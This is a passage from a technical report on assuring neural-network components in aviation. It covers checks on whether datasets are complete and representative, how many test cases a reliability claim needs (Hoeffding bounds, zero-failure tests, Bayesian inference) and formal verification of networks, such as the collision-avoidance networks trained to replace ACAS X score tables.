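Coverage does not show whether conditions occur in the right proportions. A common check is the chi-squared test, which compares the number of images in each range with the number expected. If there are *n* images in total, *O<sub>i</sub>* of them in range *i*, and the expected share of that range is *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

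$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - n p_i)^2}{n p_i}$$

A large χ² value means that chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But the same differences in proportions give a larger value when there are more data. Suppose engineers expect a quarter of the images in each of four ranges of sun height, and the actual shares are 25.5, 24.5, 25 and 25 per cent. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.2, far below the usual limit of 7.8. With a million images, it is 200, and the data fail the test.

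In their study of distributions, Stefani and colleagues encountered this problem with simulations of collision avoidance. The time until closest approach was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, but the test rejected it however they divided it into ranges. They replaced the test with two measures of the size of the difference. One is Cramér's *V*, which for this purpose is √(χ²/*n*). It is 0.014 in the example above, whatever the number of images. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

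$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the actual share of range *i*. It reacts strongly when conditions that should be common are almost absent from the data. Stefani and colleagues propose treating a *V* of 0.4 or a *D* of 0.5 as a failure, but no regulator has set these limits.

The difference in altitude between the two aircraft shows why coverage is not enough. The data covered about 90 per cent of its ranges, but *D* was 1.04, a clear failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the expected distribution extended to 2,800 feet in both directions.

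The paper reports a *V* of only 0.17 for the same data and rates it good, which is hard to reconcile with this description. If the expected distribution put half its probability beyond 500 feet and only a tenth of the data fell there, the formula would give a *V* of at least 0.8. The published figure may come from also dividing by the number of ranges. A reviewer who relied on the published figure would wrongly accept data that fail the other measure.

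A mismatch can also mean that the expected distribution is wrong. Stefani and colleagues based theirs on expert judgement and acknowledge that real encounters probably do cluster at small altitude differences. They recommend taking the expected distribution from operational records if possible, otherwise from representative simulations, and from physical assumptions or expert opinion only as a last resort.

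Checking one parameter at a time can also miss absent combinations. If half the images show a low sun and half show a wet taxiway, both shares may be correct even though no image shows the two together.

### Auditing the labels

An audit of the labels should measure their error rate. Independent annotators can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and experts can then settle any disagreements. If 12 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 1.2 per cent. The sample has to include images labelled "no sign", because these will contain signs that the original annotators overlooked.

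Label errors do the most harm when annotators and the network make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 test images contain a sign, and the network misses exactly the 100 in which the sign stands against a low sun. Its recall is 90 per cent. If the annotators overlooked 60 of those 100 signs, only 940 signs have labels. The network found 900 of them, so its recall appears to be 95.7 per cent. An overall error rate would hide this problem, so engineers need separate rates for difficult conditions.

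Software can help by pointing out suspicious labels. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* describes a trial of Cleanlab, a tool that flags images where a trained network confidently predicts something other than the label. The trial used photographs of aircraft with dents or lightning damage. Cleanlab flagged no labels in the test data and three in the training and tuning data, but all three were correct and the network had missed the damage.

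The trial is weak evidence about the tool because the network had already learned from the flagged images. In any case, a list of suspicious labels cannot replace a random sample, because the tool may miss wrong labels.

### Keeping the test data independent

Test data should follow the same distribution as the training data but be independent of them. The two sets can be dependent even if they share no images. For example, a camera that takes ten images per second records many nearly identical views of each sign. If developers split these images at random, some views of a sign end up in the training data and others in the test data. The network can then pass the test by memorizing that sign.

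Dividing the data by airport, or at least by flight, prevents this. The split may also change the distribution, for example if the test airports happen to be sunnier, so engineers should compare the distributions again afterward. They can support a claim of independence with a record of where each image came from and a search for similar images across the training and test data. They also need evidence that the training process never had access to the test data.

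In the MLEAP trial, Cleanlab identified 143 of 3,659 training images of dents and 2 of 28 training images of lightning damage as near-duplicates. The published counts cover each portion of the data separately, so they do not show whether any test image closely resembles a training image, which would make the test data less independent.

Developers also need to take care when dividing data that includes altered copies into training and test sets. MLEAP's researchers made 20 altered copies of each lightning image to enlarge the dataset. If developers made such copies before dividing the data at random, the training data would contain other versions of almost every test image.

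### Finding missing examples from formal requirements

A dataset can cover the ODD well and still lack examples that show what a requirement means. Agogino and colleagues suggest looking for such gaps with FLIP, a metric originally meant for judging sets of software tests. FLIP breaks a formal requirement into its elementary conditions and generates a test obligation for each one, which describes a case where that condition affects whether the system meets the requirement.

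Suppose the requirement is that whenever a sign is visible (*v*) and within 85 metres (*d*), the network shall report it (*r*). One obligation calls for a case in which *v*, *d* and *r* are all true. The other two are identical, and in temporal logic they read

$$G\big((v \land d) \Rightarrow r\big) \;\land\; F\big(\lnot(v \land d) \land \lnot r\big)$$

*G* means "always" and *F* means "at some point". The first part repeats the requirement. The second calls for a case in which there is no sign within 85 metres and the network does not report one. A network that reported a sign in every image would meet the requirement but could never fulfil this obligation.

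To apply FLIP to a dataset, engineers treat each image and its label as one test. If every image shows a sign within 85 metres, no test fulfils the second obligation, and the developers learn that they need images without signs. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours, can then generate a suitable case. For a camera, it would produce a description such as "no sign visible", and someone must still find or create a matching image.

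One picture of an empty taxiway fulfils the second obligation, so FLIP would not show that the dataset lacks signs at 100 metres. FLIP works best alongside ODD coverage, and only for requirements that engineers can write formally. When the NASA report appeared, its researchers were still studying how well FLIP measures dataset quality.

### When can synthetic images count?

Developers often generate images because real ones are scarce or expensive to label. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) describes LARD, a public dataset for detecting runways during landing. Its synthetic images came from Google Earth Studio, which can show a runway from any position the developers choose. The software also calculates where the runway's corners appear in each image, so the labels are precise. The real images came from landing videos on YouTube.

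Cappi and colleagues restricted the operational design domain to clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and light.

The real images differed from the synthetic ones in other ways too. Runways in the real images tended to be towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpits. A corner of the runway may be hidden in some real images, which never happens in the synthetic ones. For most of their checks, Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test data represented the ODD and compared the training data with them. The two sets were similar, but both could still differ from what an aircraft's camera would record.

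Cappi and colleagues leave the justification for accepting synthetic images to future work. It would require evidence that the network behaves similarly on real and synthetic images, since a difference that people barely notice may affect a network's output. Engineers could recreate real approaches in the generator and run the network on both versions. Suppose it misses the runway in 32 of 400 real images and in 32 of the 400 copies, but misses it in both images of only 4 pairs. The synthetic images would then hardly predict where the network will fail, even though the miss rates are equal.

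Engineers cannot make this comparison for conditions without real images, which are often the reason for using a generator. They can instead check the generator under the nearest conditions for which they have real images, but they then have to argue that it remains accurate beyond them. A network can also learn something unintended when its images all come from one source. Google Earth Studio, for example, puts a watermark on its images, and LARD's users are expected to crop it out.

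Synthetic images need less justification in training than in testing. If the network learns something false from them, a test on real images may reveal it. But if the test images are also synthetic, the same fault in the generator can affect both the training and test images and go unnoticed.

### What MLEAP found in aviation data

MLEAP tested methods for assessing data on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative the data are. None of the methods could isolate the effect of even some of these factors.

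A search for rare combinations of attributes in the speech recordings gave the most useful result. The least represented pairs of attributes were women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. Developers can collect more recordings from these groups or test them separately. However, the search depends on what people noted about each recording, and the speaker's role was often unknown.

The lightning damage data were 28 training images, 6 tuning images and 3 test images. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each damaged area to two numbers and plotted the results. The points for lightning were widely scattered, which could mean either that the images represented a narrow range of damage badly or that the range was vast and would need tens of thousands of images to cover. The plot could not show which explanation was correct.

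After the researchers added the altered copies, the lightning points filled the plot more evenly, which they took as a sign of better completeness. With five copies per image, the pattern for dents changed so much that the data may have become less representative. The median amount of information per image was similar before and after, which suggests that the copies mostly redistributed existing information. This information measure is the better guide, because altered copies of a few photographs cannot show a kind of damage absent from the originals.

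For collision avoidance, the researchers tried a method in which an expert states what the data should contain. They accepted any time before loss of vertical separation up to 600 seconds. The times in the data ranged from 0 to 101 seconds, so the data passed. The researchers only wanted to see whether the method was feasible, but with a limit this loose, data that omitted most of the relevant encounters would also have passed.

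Statistics on numerical representations of speech were unhelpful, and an attempt to judge the damage photographs from the network's internal features was inconclusive. The EASA deliverable describes the assessment of data quality as immature and advises against relying on any single method. It suggests that, as a first step, regulators require designers to document how they ensured that the data were complete and representative and why they chose those methods, so that experts can judge whether the work is sufficient.

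## How much testing does a performance claim need?

Suppose the developers of the sign detector have representative, accurately labelled test images, and the network misses the sign in 9 per cent of the images that contain one. A second set of images, collected just as carefully, would give a slightly different result. The requirement applies to the images the network will receive in service, so the developers need to know how far the test result could be from the true miss rate, and how many test images they need to make the difference small enough.

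### From a test score to performance in use

The true miss rate is the network's generalisation error. The generalisation gap is this error minus the error on the training data. Developers estimate the gap by subtracting the training error from the test error. A network that misses 2 per cent of signs in training and 9 per cent in the test has an estimated gap of 7 percentage points. A network with a small gap can still perform badly. For example, one that misses 40 per cent of signs in both sets has an estimated gap of zero.

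Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a test is badly misleading. Let *R* be the generalisation error, *R̂* the error on *n* test images, and *ε* the largest difference between them that the developers can tolerate. Then

$$\Pr(|\hat R - R| > \varepsilon) \le \delta = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

This holds only if the developers fixed the network before testing it on these images, the images are independent of one another, and they come from the same distribution as the images in service.

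The braking system's requirements allow the network to miss 12.4 per cent of images in use but only 10 per cent in the test. Pai takes half of this margin as the tolerance, so *ε* = 0.012, and sets *δ* to 1 in 1,000. The formula then requires 26,393 independent images. This number depends far more on the tolerance than on *δ*. Using the whole margin of 0.024 would cut it to about 6,600, while making *δ* ten times smaller would add about 8,000 images.

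Pai chooses *δ* to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the safety objective limits how often the alert malfunctions in operation, while *δ* limits the chance that the test misleads the developers. If it does, every aircraft that carries the network has the same undetected weakness. The safety assessment does not supply a value for *δ*, so the developers have to justify one separately.

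Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any quantity with a fixed range, whatever its distribution. When each result is either a hit or a miss, developers can instead use an exact binomial interval, which is the range of true miss rates for which the observed number of misses would not be surprising. If the network misses 10 per cent of the test images, an exact interval gives the same tolerance and confidence with roughly 7,400 images. It needs fewer images because the number of misses varies less when the true rate is near 10 per cent than when it is near 50 per cent, and Hoeffding's inequality has to cover both cases.

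### Testing the safety target directly

Developers can also test the component's own limit, which is to leave fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. Each complete encounter with a sign then counts as one trial. If the component fails with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance of no failure in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a claim at 95 per cent confidence, a component exactly at the limit must have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

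$$(1-0.0002)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 14{,}978$$

Hoeffding's inequality would demand about 37 million encounters for the same claim, so it is a poor tool for rare failures.

A single failure makes the test much longer.

| Unconfirmed signs in the test | Independent encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 38,800 |

At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take 7,500 flights. The developers must also choose a row before testing starts. If they plan for 15,000 encounters and continue to 23,700 only if they see one failure, a component exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

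Good components can fail this test too. If the network misses 1 image in 10 and its misses are independent, the component leaves about 0.5 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, a quarter of what the limit allows. It still has a 53 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15,000 encounters. For a component to have a 90 per cent chance of passing without a failure, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. A test plan that permits a few failures takes longer but rejects fewer good components.

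The longer test after a failure is valid only if the developers don't change the network. Usually they will want to retrain it, which can change every weight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. The developers therefore have to restart the test count after retraining.

### Starting with some confidence

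The figure of 15,000 encounters does not reflect what the developers already know about the component. Bayesian methods combine test results with prior confidence, which the assessor must base on other evidence, such as the record of similar systems. Assessors can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for an unknown failure rate, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

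Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure probability is no higher than a demanding target *t*, and wants to claim that it is below a looser limit *b*. After *n* independent trials without failure, the lowest justified confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{\theta(1-t)^n}{\theta(1-t)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

In the worst case, the component either only just meets the target or only just exceeds the limit. If the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the sign detector leaves at most 1 sign in 100,000 unconfirmed, about 3,900 encounters without failure are enough to raise confidence that it meets the limit of 2 in 10,000 to 95 per cent, a quarter of the original number. But the assessor must justify that initial 90 per cent confidence that the component is twenty times better than it needs to be, and for a new kind of network that may be harder than running the longer test.

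In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the lowest probability that software will handle a given number of future demands correctly, when the assessor can give only the probabilities that the software's failure rate falls within each of a few ranges.

A single failure can reduce confidence gained in this way, and restoring it can take many more correct decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. In their example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the calculation ignores the type of failure, about 10 billion more correct decisions restore the lost confidence.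 If it includes the type, about a thousand times as many are needed. Under weaker prior assumptions, no number of correct decisions is enough, because those assumptions allow a sceptic to have held that a good monitor would almost never fail in that particular way.

The numbers are illustrative, but the sign detector's developers should still record missed signs and false alerts separately, because a combined count can make the detector look better than the evidence justifies.

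### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume the trials are independent. The twelve images of a sign are nearly identical, so 26,393 images could come from only 2,200 encounters and provide much less information than 26,393 independent trials would.

One remedy is to treat each encounter as a single measurement, the share of its images that the network misses. This share lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and 26,393 independent encounters are enough for 99.9 per cent confidence, however strongly the images within each one are correlated. Testing the safety target directly takes 15,000 encounters at a lower confidence level, or about 34,500 at 99.9 per cent. Testing the network image by image therefore saves far fewer encounters than the number of images suggests.

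Encounters can also be correlated, for instance when they share an airport, an afternoon or a dirty lens. The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* was tested on 3,488 real images, all from nine flights. Suppose it had made no errors. If the images were independent trials, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,160. If the images from each flight succeed or fail together, there are only nine trials, and we could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 28 per cent. Testing the detector's target of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure.

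If an assessor doubts that decisions are independent, a long run of successes can lower their confidence. In the 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad let the outcome of each decision depend on the one before. The doubtful assessor's confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls, and with enough successes it approaches zero. This is because a long run without failure may mean that the software is reliable, or that it spent the whole test in easy conditions that persist for a long time. The longer the run, the better the second explanation fits compared with a reliable system that still fails occasionally.

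In a worst-case analysis, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases where a test with some failures justifies more confidence than a test with none. A likely reason is that isolated failures are evidence that the test did not contain long runs of easy cases. The results show that an assessor needs both the total number of encounters and evidence of their variety, such as a record of how many airports, seasons and lighting conditions they covered.

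### Using the same test set again

A test set also loses value each time developers use it to choose a network. If they test *M* finished networks on the same images, the chance that at least one result is off by more than *ε* is at most *M* times as large:

$$\delta = 2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 networks, the braking system's test needs about 42,400 images instead of 26,400. This increase is modest, but the formula assumes that the developers fixed all 100 networks before the first test. If they use each result to design the next network, they have to count every network that the results could have led them to build. Even if they learn only whether each network passed, twenty rounds could lead to any of about a million networks, which raises the number of images to about 74,500. Exact scores or a list of the missed images could lead to far more networks.

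In the EASA and Daedalean report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) accept that developers may evaluate several models on one test set, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantees. As a control, the runway detector's developers proposed that a separate certification team keep the test images, run the tests and return the results. The team could describe the failures in general terms but would not release the images. Each description still influences the next network, so the final result is more convincing if it comes from images not used in earlier rounds.

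### Bounds based on model complexity

Training is an extreme case of reuse, because the algorithm uses the same images to choose among all the networks that the weights could describe. Pai suggests using the Hoeffding calculation to set the size of the training set as well as the test set. But the formula, as written, has no term for choosing among networks, so it applies only to images that the developers did not use to select the network.

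Bounds on the generalisation gap add the missing term. The simplest version uses the number of possible networks. A network with 100 weights of 8 bits each can take 2<sup>800</sup> forms. With this number in place of *M*, a million independent training examples and *δ* at 1 in 1,000, the formula puts the error in use within 1.7 percentage points of the training error. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 26,393 training images, the same formula limits the gap to 2,050 percentage points, which is true but useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

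More refined bounds replace the count with another measure of complexity. Some use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the networks could sort into two groups in every possible way. Others use the size of the weights. Many of these bounds must hold for every network the weights could describe, including those that memorise the training images, so they can be very loose even when the trained network generalises well.

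In the MLEAP experiments on aviation systems, Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep networks. They warn that some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse network. For a large vision network, a test on fresh data is better evidence than any of these bounds.

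In *Probabilistic Verification of Black Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) looks for a statement in a chosen formal language that correctly describes a system's observed behaviour. The sample size needed depends on the complexity of the set of possible statements, measured by its VC dimension, rather than on the complexity of the network. In Blohm's experiments, the sample sizes were manageable even for complex sets of statements. Engineers still have to check that the resulting statement is strong enough to be useful for safety.

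### Weighting results by expected use

If the mix of conditions in a test differs from the mix in service, adding images in the same proportions makes the measured miss rate more precise but does not correct it. Suppose the network misses 60 per cent of signs against a low sun and 8 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of test images show a low sun, the network misses 9.0 per cent overall and passes. If 10 per cent of images in service show a low sun, it misses 13.2 per cent in service, more than the 12.4 per cent allowed.

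The component's limit is even more sensitive to encounters missing from the test. If 1 encounter in 5,000 is of a kind that the test omits, the component could fail in all of those encounters and reach its limit without failing once in the test.

When developers know how the mixture differs, they can measure the failure rate *p<sub>i</sub>* in each condition separately and weight it by the share *w<sub>i</sub>* of operations in which the condition occurs:

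$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. An operator with more low-sun taxiing can put its own shares into the formula without repeating the tests, as long as behaviour within each condition is the same. But each *p<sub>i</sub>* is uncertain, and an error in the shares directly affects the result.

Weighting can also make a zero-failure test too easy to pass. Suppose developers divide 15,000 encounters equally among clear light, rain and low sun, although 90 per cent of operations take place in clear light. A component that fails only in clear light, in 1 encounter out of 4,500, has an overall failure rate of 2 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. It has a 33 per cent chance of passing the test, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Extra tests in difficult conditions are useful for finding faults, but developers should add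 them to a test with the normal mixture of conditions rather than replace part of that test with them.

The runway detector's developers used Bayesian safety validation, which needs less testing. Like NASA's SYSAI tool, it fits a surrogate model to a few well-chosen simulations. It then weights the model's predictions by how often each distance and approach angle is expected to occur. After 33 simulated approaches, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, against a target of 1 in 10,000. The developers had stopped early on purpose to show what happens when a detector misses its target. One remedy they suggested was to activate the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway.

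Thirty-three runs are enough to produce such an estimate because the surrogate assumes that neighbouring conditions have similar outcomes. This assumption also means that the method can miss isolated failures. The method is well suited to showing that a network fails to meet a requirement. To show that a network meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, developers also need evidence that the surrogate and the simulator are accurate enough.

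### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a component report a set of possible answers, with a statistical guarantee. Developers run the network on fresh labelled examples, score how poorly each correct answer fits the network's output, and choose a high score as the threshold. In service, the component reports every answer that scores no higher than the threshold, so it may report "sign", "no sign" or both. If the new example and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the component omits the correct answer no more often on average than a rate chosen in advance.

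For a rate of 2 in 10,000, the method needs at least 4,999 examples, about a third of the number for zero-failure testing. It needs fewer partly because its guarantee is only an average over all the sets of examples that the developers might have collected. With 4,999 examples, there is a 37 per cent chance that the threshold they get omits the correct answer more often than 2 times in 10,000. Reducing this chance to 5 per cent takes 14,978 examples, the same number as zero-failure testing.

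Galibert and colleagues list conformal prediction, hypothesis tests and simulation as analyses that can supplement generalisation bounds. Conformal prediction suits a system that can act sensibly on "not sure". A component that always reports both answers never omits the correct one, so developers also need to limit how often it may be undecided and define a safe response for when it is. Correlated images and changed conditions also weaken conformal prediction's guarantee, because the examples are then no longer exchangeable.

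### Searching for failures

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so engineers also search for them deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, controls the disturbances in a simulator. For the braking system, it might vary the glare, the camera's vibration and the aircraft's path at each moment. It receives a reward for causing a failure, and the reward is larger if the disturbances are likely to occur. Three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so a failure that requires all three would earn a larger reward than one that requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

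Engineers can use the resulting list of plausible system failures to improve the network, restrict the ODD or add a scenario to the hazard analysis. According to *Formal and Practical Elements*, the method applies to systems that make a sequence of decisions, and researchers had not extended it to models that process single images. The method therefore suits the complete braking system better than the network alone.

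The share of searches that end in failure is not a failure rate. Suppose engineers run 1,000 simulated images, half with a low sun, and the network misses 300 of the low-sun images and 1 of the others. The raw miss rate is 30.1 per cent. If low sun accounts for only 2 per cent of images in service, each low-sun result should count 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 times and each other result 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 times. The estimate becomes

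$$\frac{300 \times 0.04 + 1 \times 1.96}{1000} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 per cent. This correction, called importance sampling, requires the engineers to know how likely the search was to choose each case, and every case that matters must have had some chance of being chosen. An adaptive search keeps changing its choices and may abandon whole regions where it found nothing early on, so its results usually do not permit the correction. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, since the system may be safe or the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places.

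### Failures too rare to test for

For a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane, the limit is on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour. The zero-failure formula requires 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

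They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to test, repair each fault and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the extrapolation suggested that developers would have to remove 23 faults and would need about 340,000 years to find the last. The other is to combine several less reliable versions and multiply their failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, which also needs evidence. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers would have to test for more than a thousand years to have a reasonable chance of seeing a joint failure.

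Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who has no prior knowledge of a system and sees it run for *T* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *T* hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing.

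Strong prior confidence could shorten the test, but that confidence also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects. For an assessor who starts from ignorance, the expected probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92 per cent, which is far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is ten times better than the limit would still need about 830 million hours without failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that such methods need very strong prior beliefs and give enough confidence only when requirements are less extreme.

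*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing in the safety validation of the most critical software. But another part of the standard recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The most promising objection to these arguments is that testing can be made faster. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system with one input a day could be tested to this level in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second, but they dismiss the case because real-time systems such as flight controls receive many inputs per second. A sign detector, however, has few separate encounters. If it has one every two hours, a limit of one failure per billion hours is equivalent to two failures per billion encounters. Showing that the detector meets this limit requires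 about 1.5 billion encounters without failure. A thousand computers that each simulate one encounter per second would finish in 17 days.

The number of tests is then no longer an obstacle, but the simulator has to represent reality to the same standard. If it omits a situation that occurs in 1 encounter in a million, and the network always fails in that situation, the true failure probability is 500 times the limit and the simulated test cannot reveal it. About 3 million real encounters without the situation would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that it is this common. But an omitted situation that occurs in only 2 encounters in a billion could be enough to reach the limit, and ruling that out would take about 1.5 billion real encounters.

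## What can mathematical proof establish about a neural network?

Testing examines one input at a time, so even a billion simulated aircraft encounters leave some doubt about the next one. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody thought to test. In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely, for instance that a network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is more than 10 miles away. A software tool then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

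Mathematical proof works best when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities and someone can state what the network should do with them. Aircraft collision avoidance is the most studied case because, unlike with camera images, a decision table already contains the right answers.

### Three methods on a three-neuron network

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The toy network below has three of these neurons and steers a taxiing aircraft back to the centreline. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method using a similar network.

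The input *x* is the aircraft's sideways position, from −1 (left edge) to 1 (right edge). One neuron produces a command to steer left, *a*, another a command to steer right, *b*, and the third adds them to give the total steering effort, *y*:

$$a=\max(0,x),\qquad b=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=a+b$$

Suppose the effort must never exceed 1.5.

Katz and colleagues use constraint solving with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Engineers give it the network's equations, the range of *x* and the opposite of the requirement, *y* > 1.5. Each neuron is either on, passing its sum along, or off. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, only linear equations remain, and these are easy to solve. If only *a* is on, *y* equals *x*, and if only *b* is on, *y* equals −*x*. Both values are at most 1. If both neurons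 are on or both are off, *x* and *y* are zero. No case allows *y* to exceed 1.5, so the requirement is proved. Had the limit been 0.8, the solver could have returned *x* = 0.9 as a counterexample.

The number of cases can double with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairing them one at a time, and splitting into cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so some questions may still take extremely long to answer.

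Abstract interpretation avoids the cases by calculating with ranges instead of exact values. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5. An effort of 2 would require the aircraft to be at both edges at once, but the calculation doesn't rule this out because it ignores that *a* and *b* depend on the same *x*.

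One remedy is to split the input range at zero and treat each half separately. Another is to bound each neuron by a straight line in *x*. Between −1 and 1, *a* is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is never above (1 − *x*)/2, so

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1$$

which proves the requirement without any splitting.

Reachability analysis calculates the set of outputs that the network can produce. Suppose the left and right commands, *a* and *b*, must never both exceed 0.3. On a plot of *a* against *b*, the possible pairs form an L along the two axes, and no point on the L breaks the rule. However, the exact set can split at every neuron, so tools often enclose it in a simpler shape. The smallest convex shape around the L is a triangle that contains the point (0.4, 0.4). An analysis based on the triangle would therefore report a possible violation that the network cannot produce.

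| Method | What a reported violation means |
|---|---|
| SMT solving | The solver supplies an input that breaks the property, so the fault is real |
| Abstract interpretation | The bounds were too loose to prove the property, and there may be no fault |
| Exact reachability | Some real input produces the forbidden output |
| Approximate reachability | The enclosing shape overlaps the forbidden region, and there may be no fault |

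Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Engineers can run the network on any counterexample to check that it still holds with rounding. If a proof leaves almost no margin, rounding could make the network violate the property.

### Local robustness and functional requirements

Many proofs about image networks concern local robustness. A network *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same answer for every input *x*′ within a distance *δ*:

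$$\|x'-x\|\le\delta\;\Rightarrow\;f(x')=f(x)$$

With images, a common choice lets every pixel change by 1 of 255 brightness steps.

Local robustness does not require the network's answer to be correct. If the sign detector misses a sign and is locally robust at that image, it also misses the sign in every slightly altered version. Local robustness at one image also guarantees little about the next image from the camera. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots moves about 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, which changes many pixels by far more than one step.

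Haze and blur are also large changes when measured pixel by pixel. Agogino and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that represents them directly. This can make the question simpler and more realistic, because brightening a whole image by up to 20 steps involves only one unknown, however many pixels the image has.

Proving local robustness at many test images does not establish it everywhere. No useful network could be locally robust everywhere, because its classification has to change somewhere between an image with a sign and one without. DeepSafe, another tool in the NASA report, groups known inputs that share a label into regions and checks each region.

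A functional requirement states which outputs are acceptable over a range of meaningful conditions. For example, a collision-avoidance network should output "no conflict" whenever an intruder, in any direction, is more than about 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. An output that violates this requirement is wrong advice, whether or not the network is stable around that input.

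Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports a check of this kind on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The check showed that the network always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The developers had not intended the second behavior.

### The first proofs for collision avoidance

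ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of other aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds turns. Their designers modelled encounters as a series of decisions under uncertainty and calculated a score for each piece of advice in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current situation and issues the advice with the best score.

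The table of scores is too large for the memory of the aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. The table for turns still exceeds 2 gigabytes after a roughly 180-fold reduction, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

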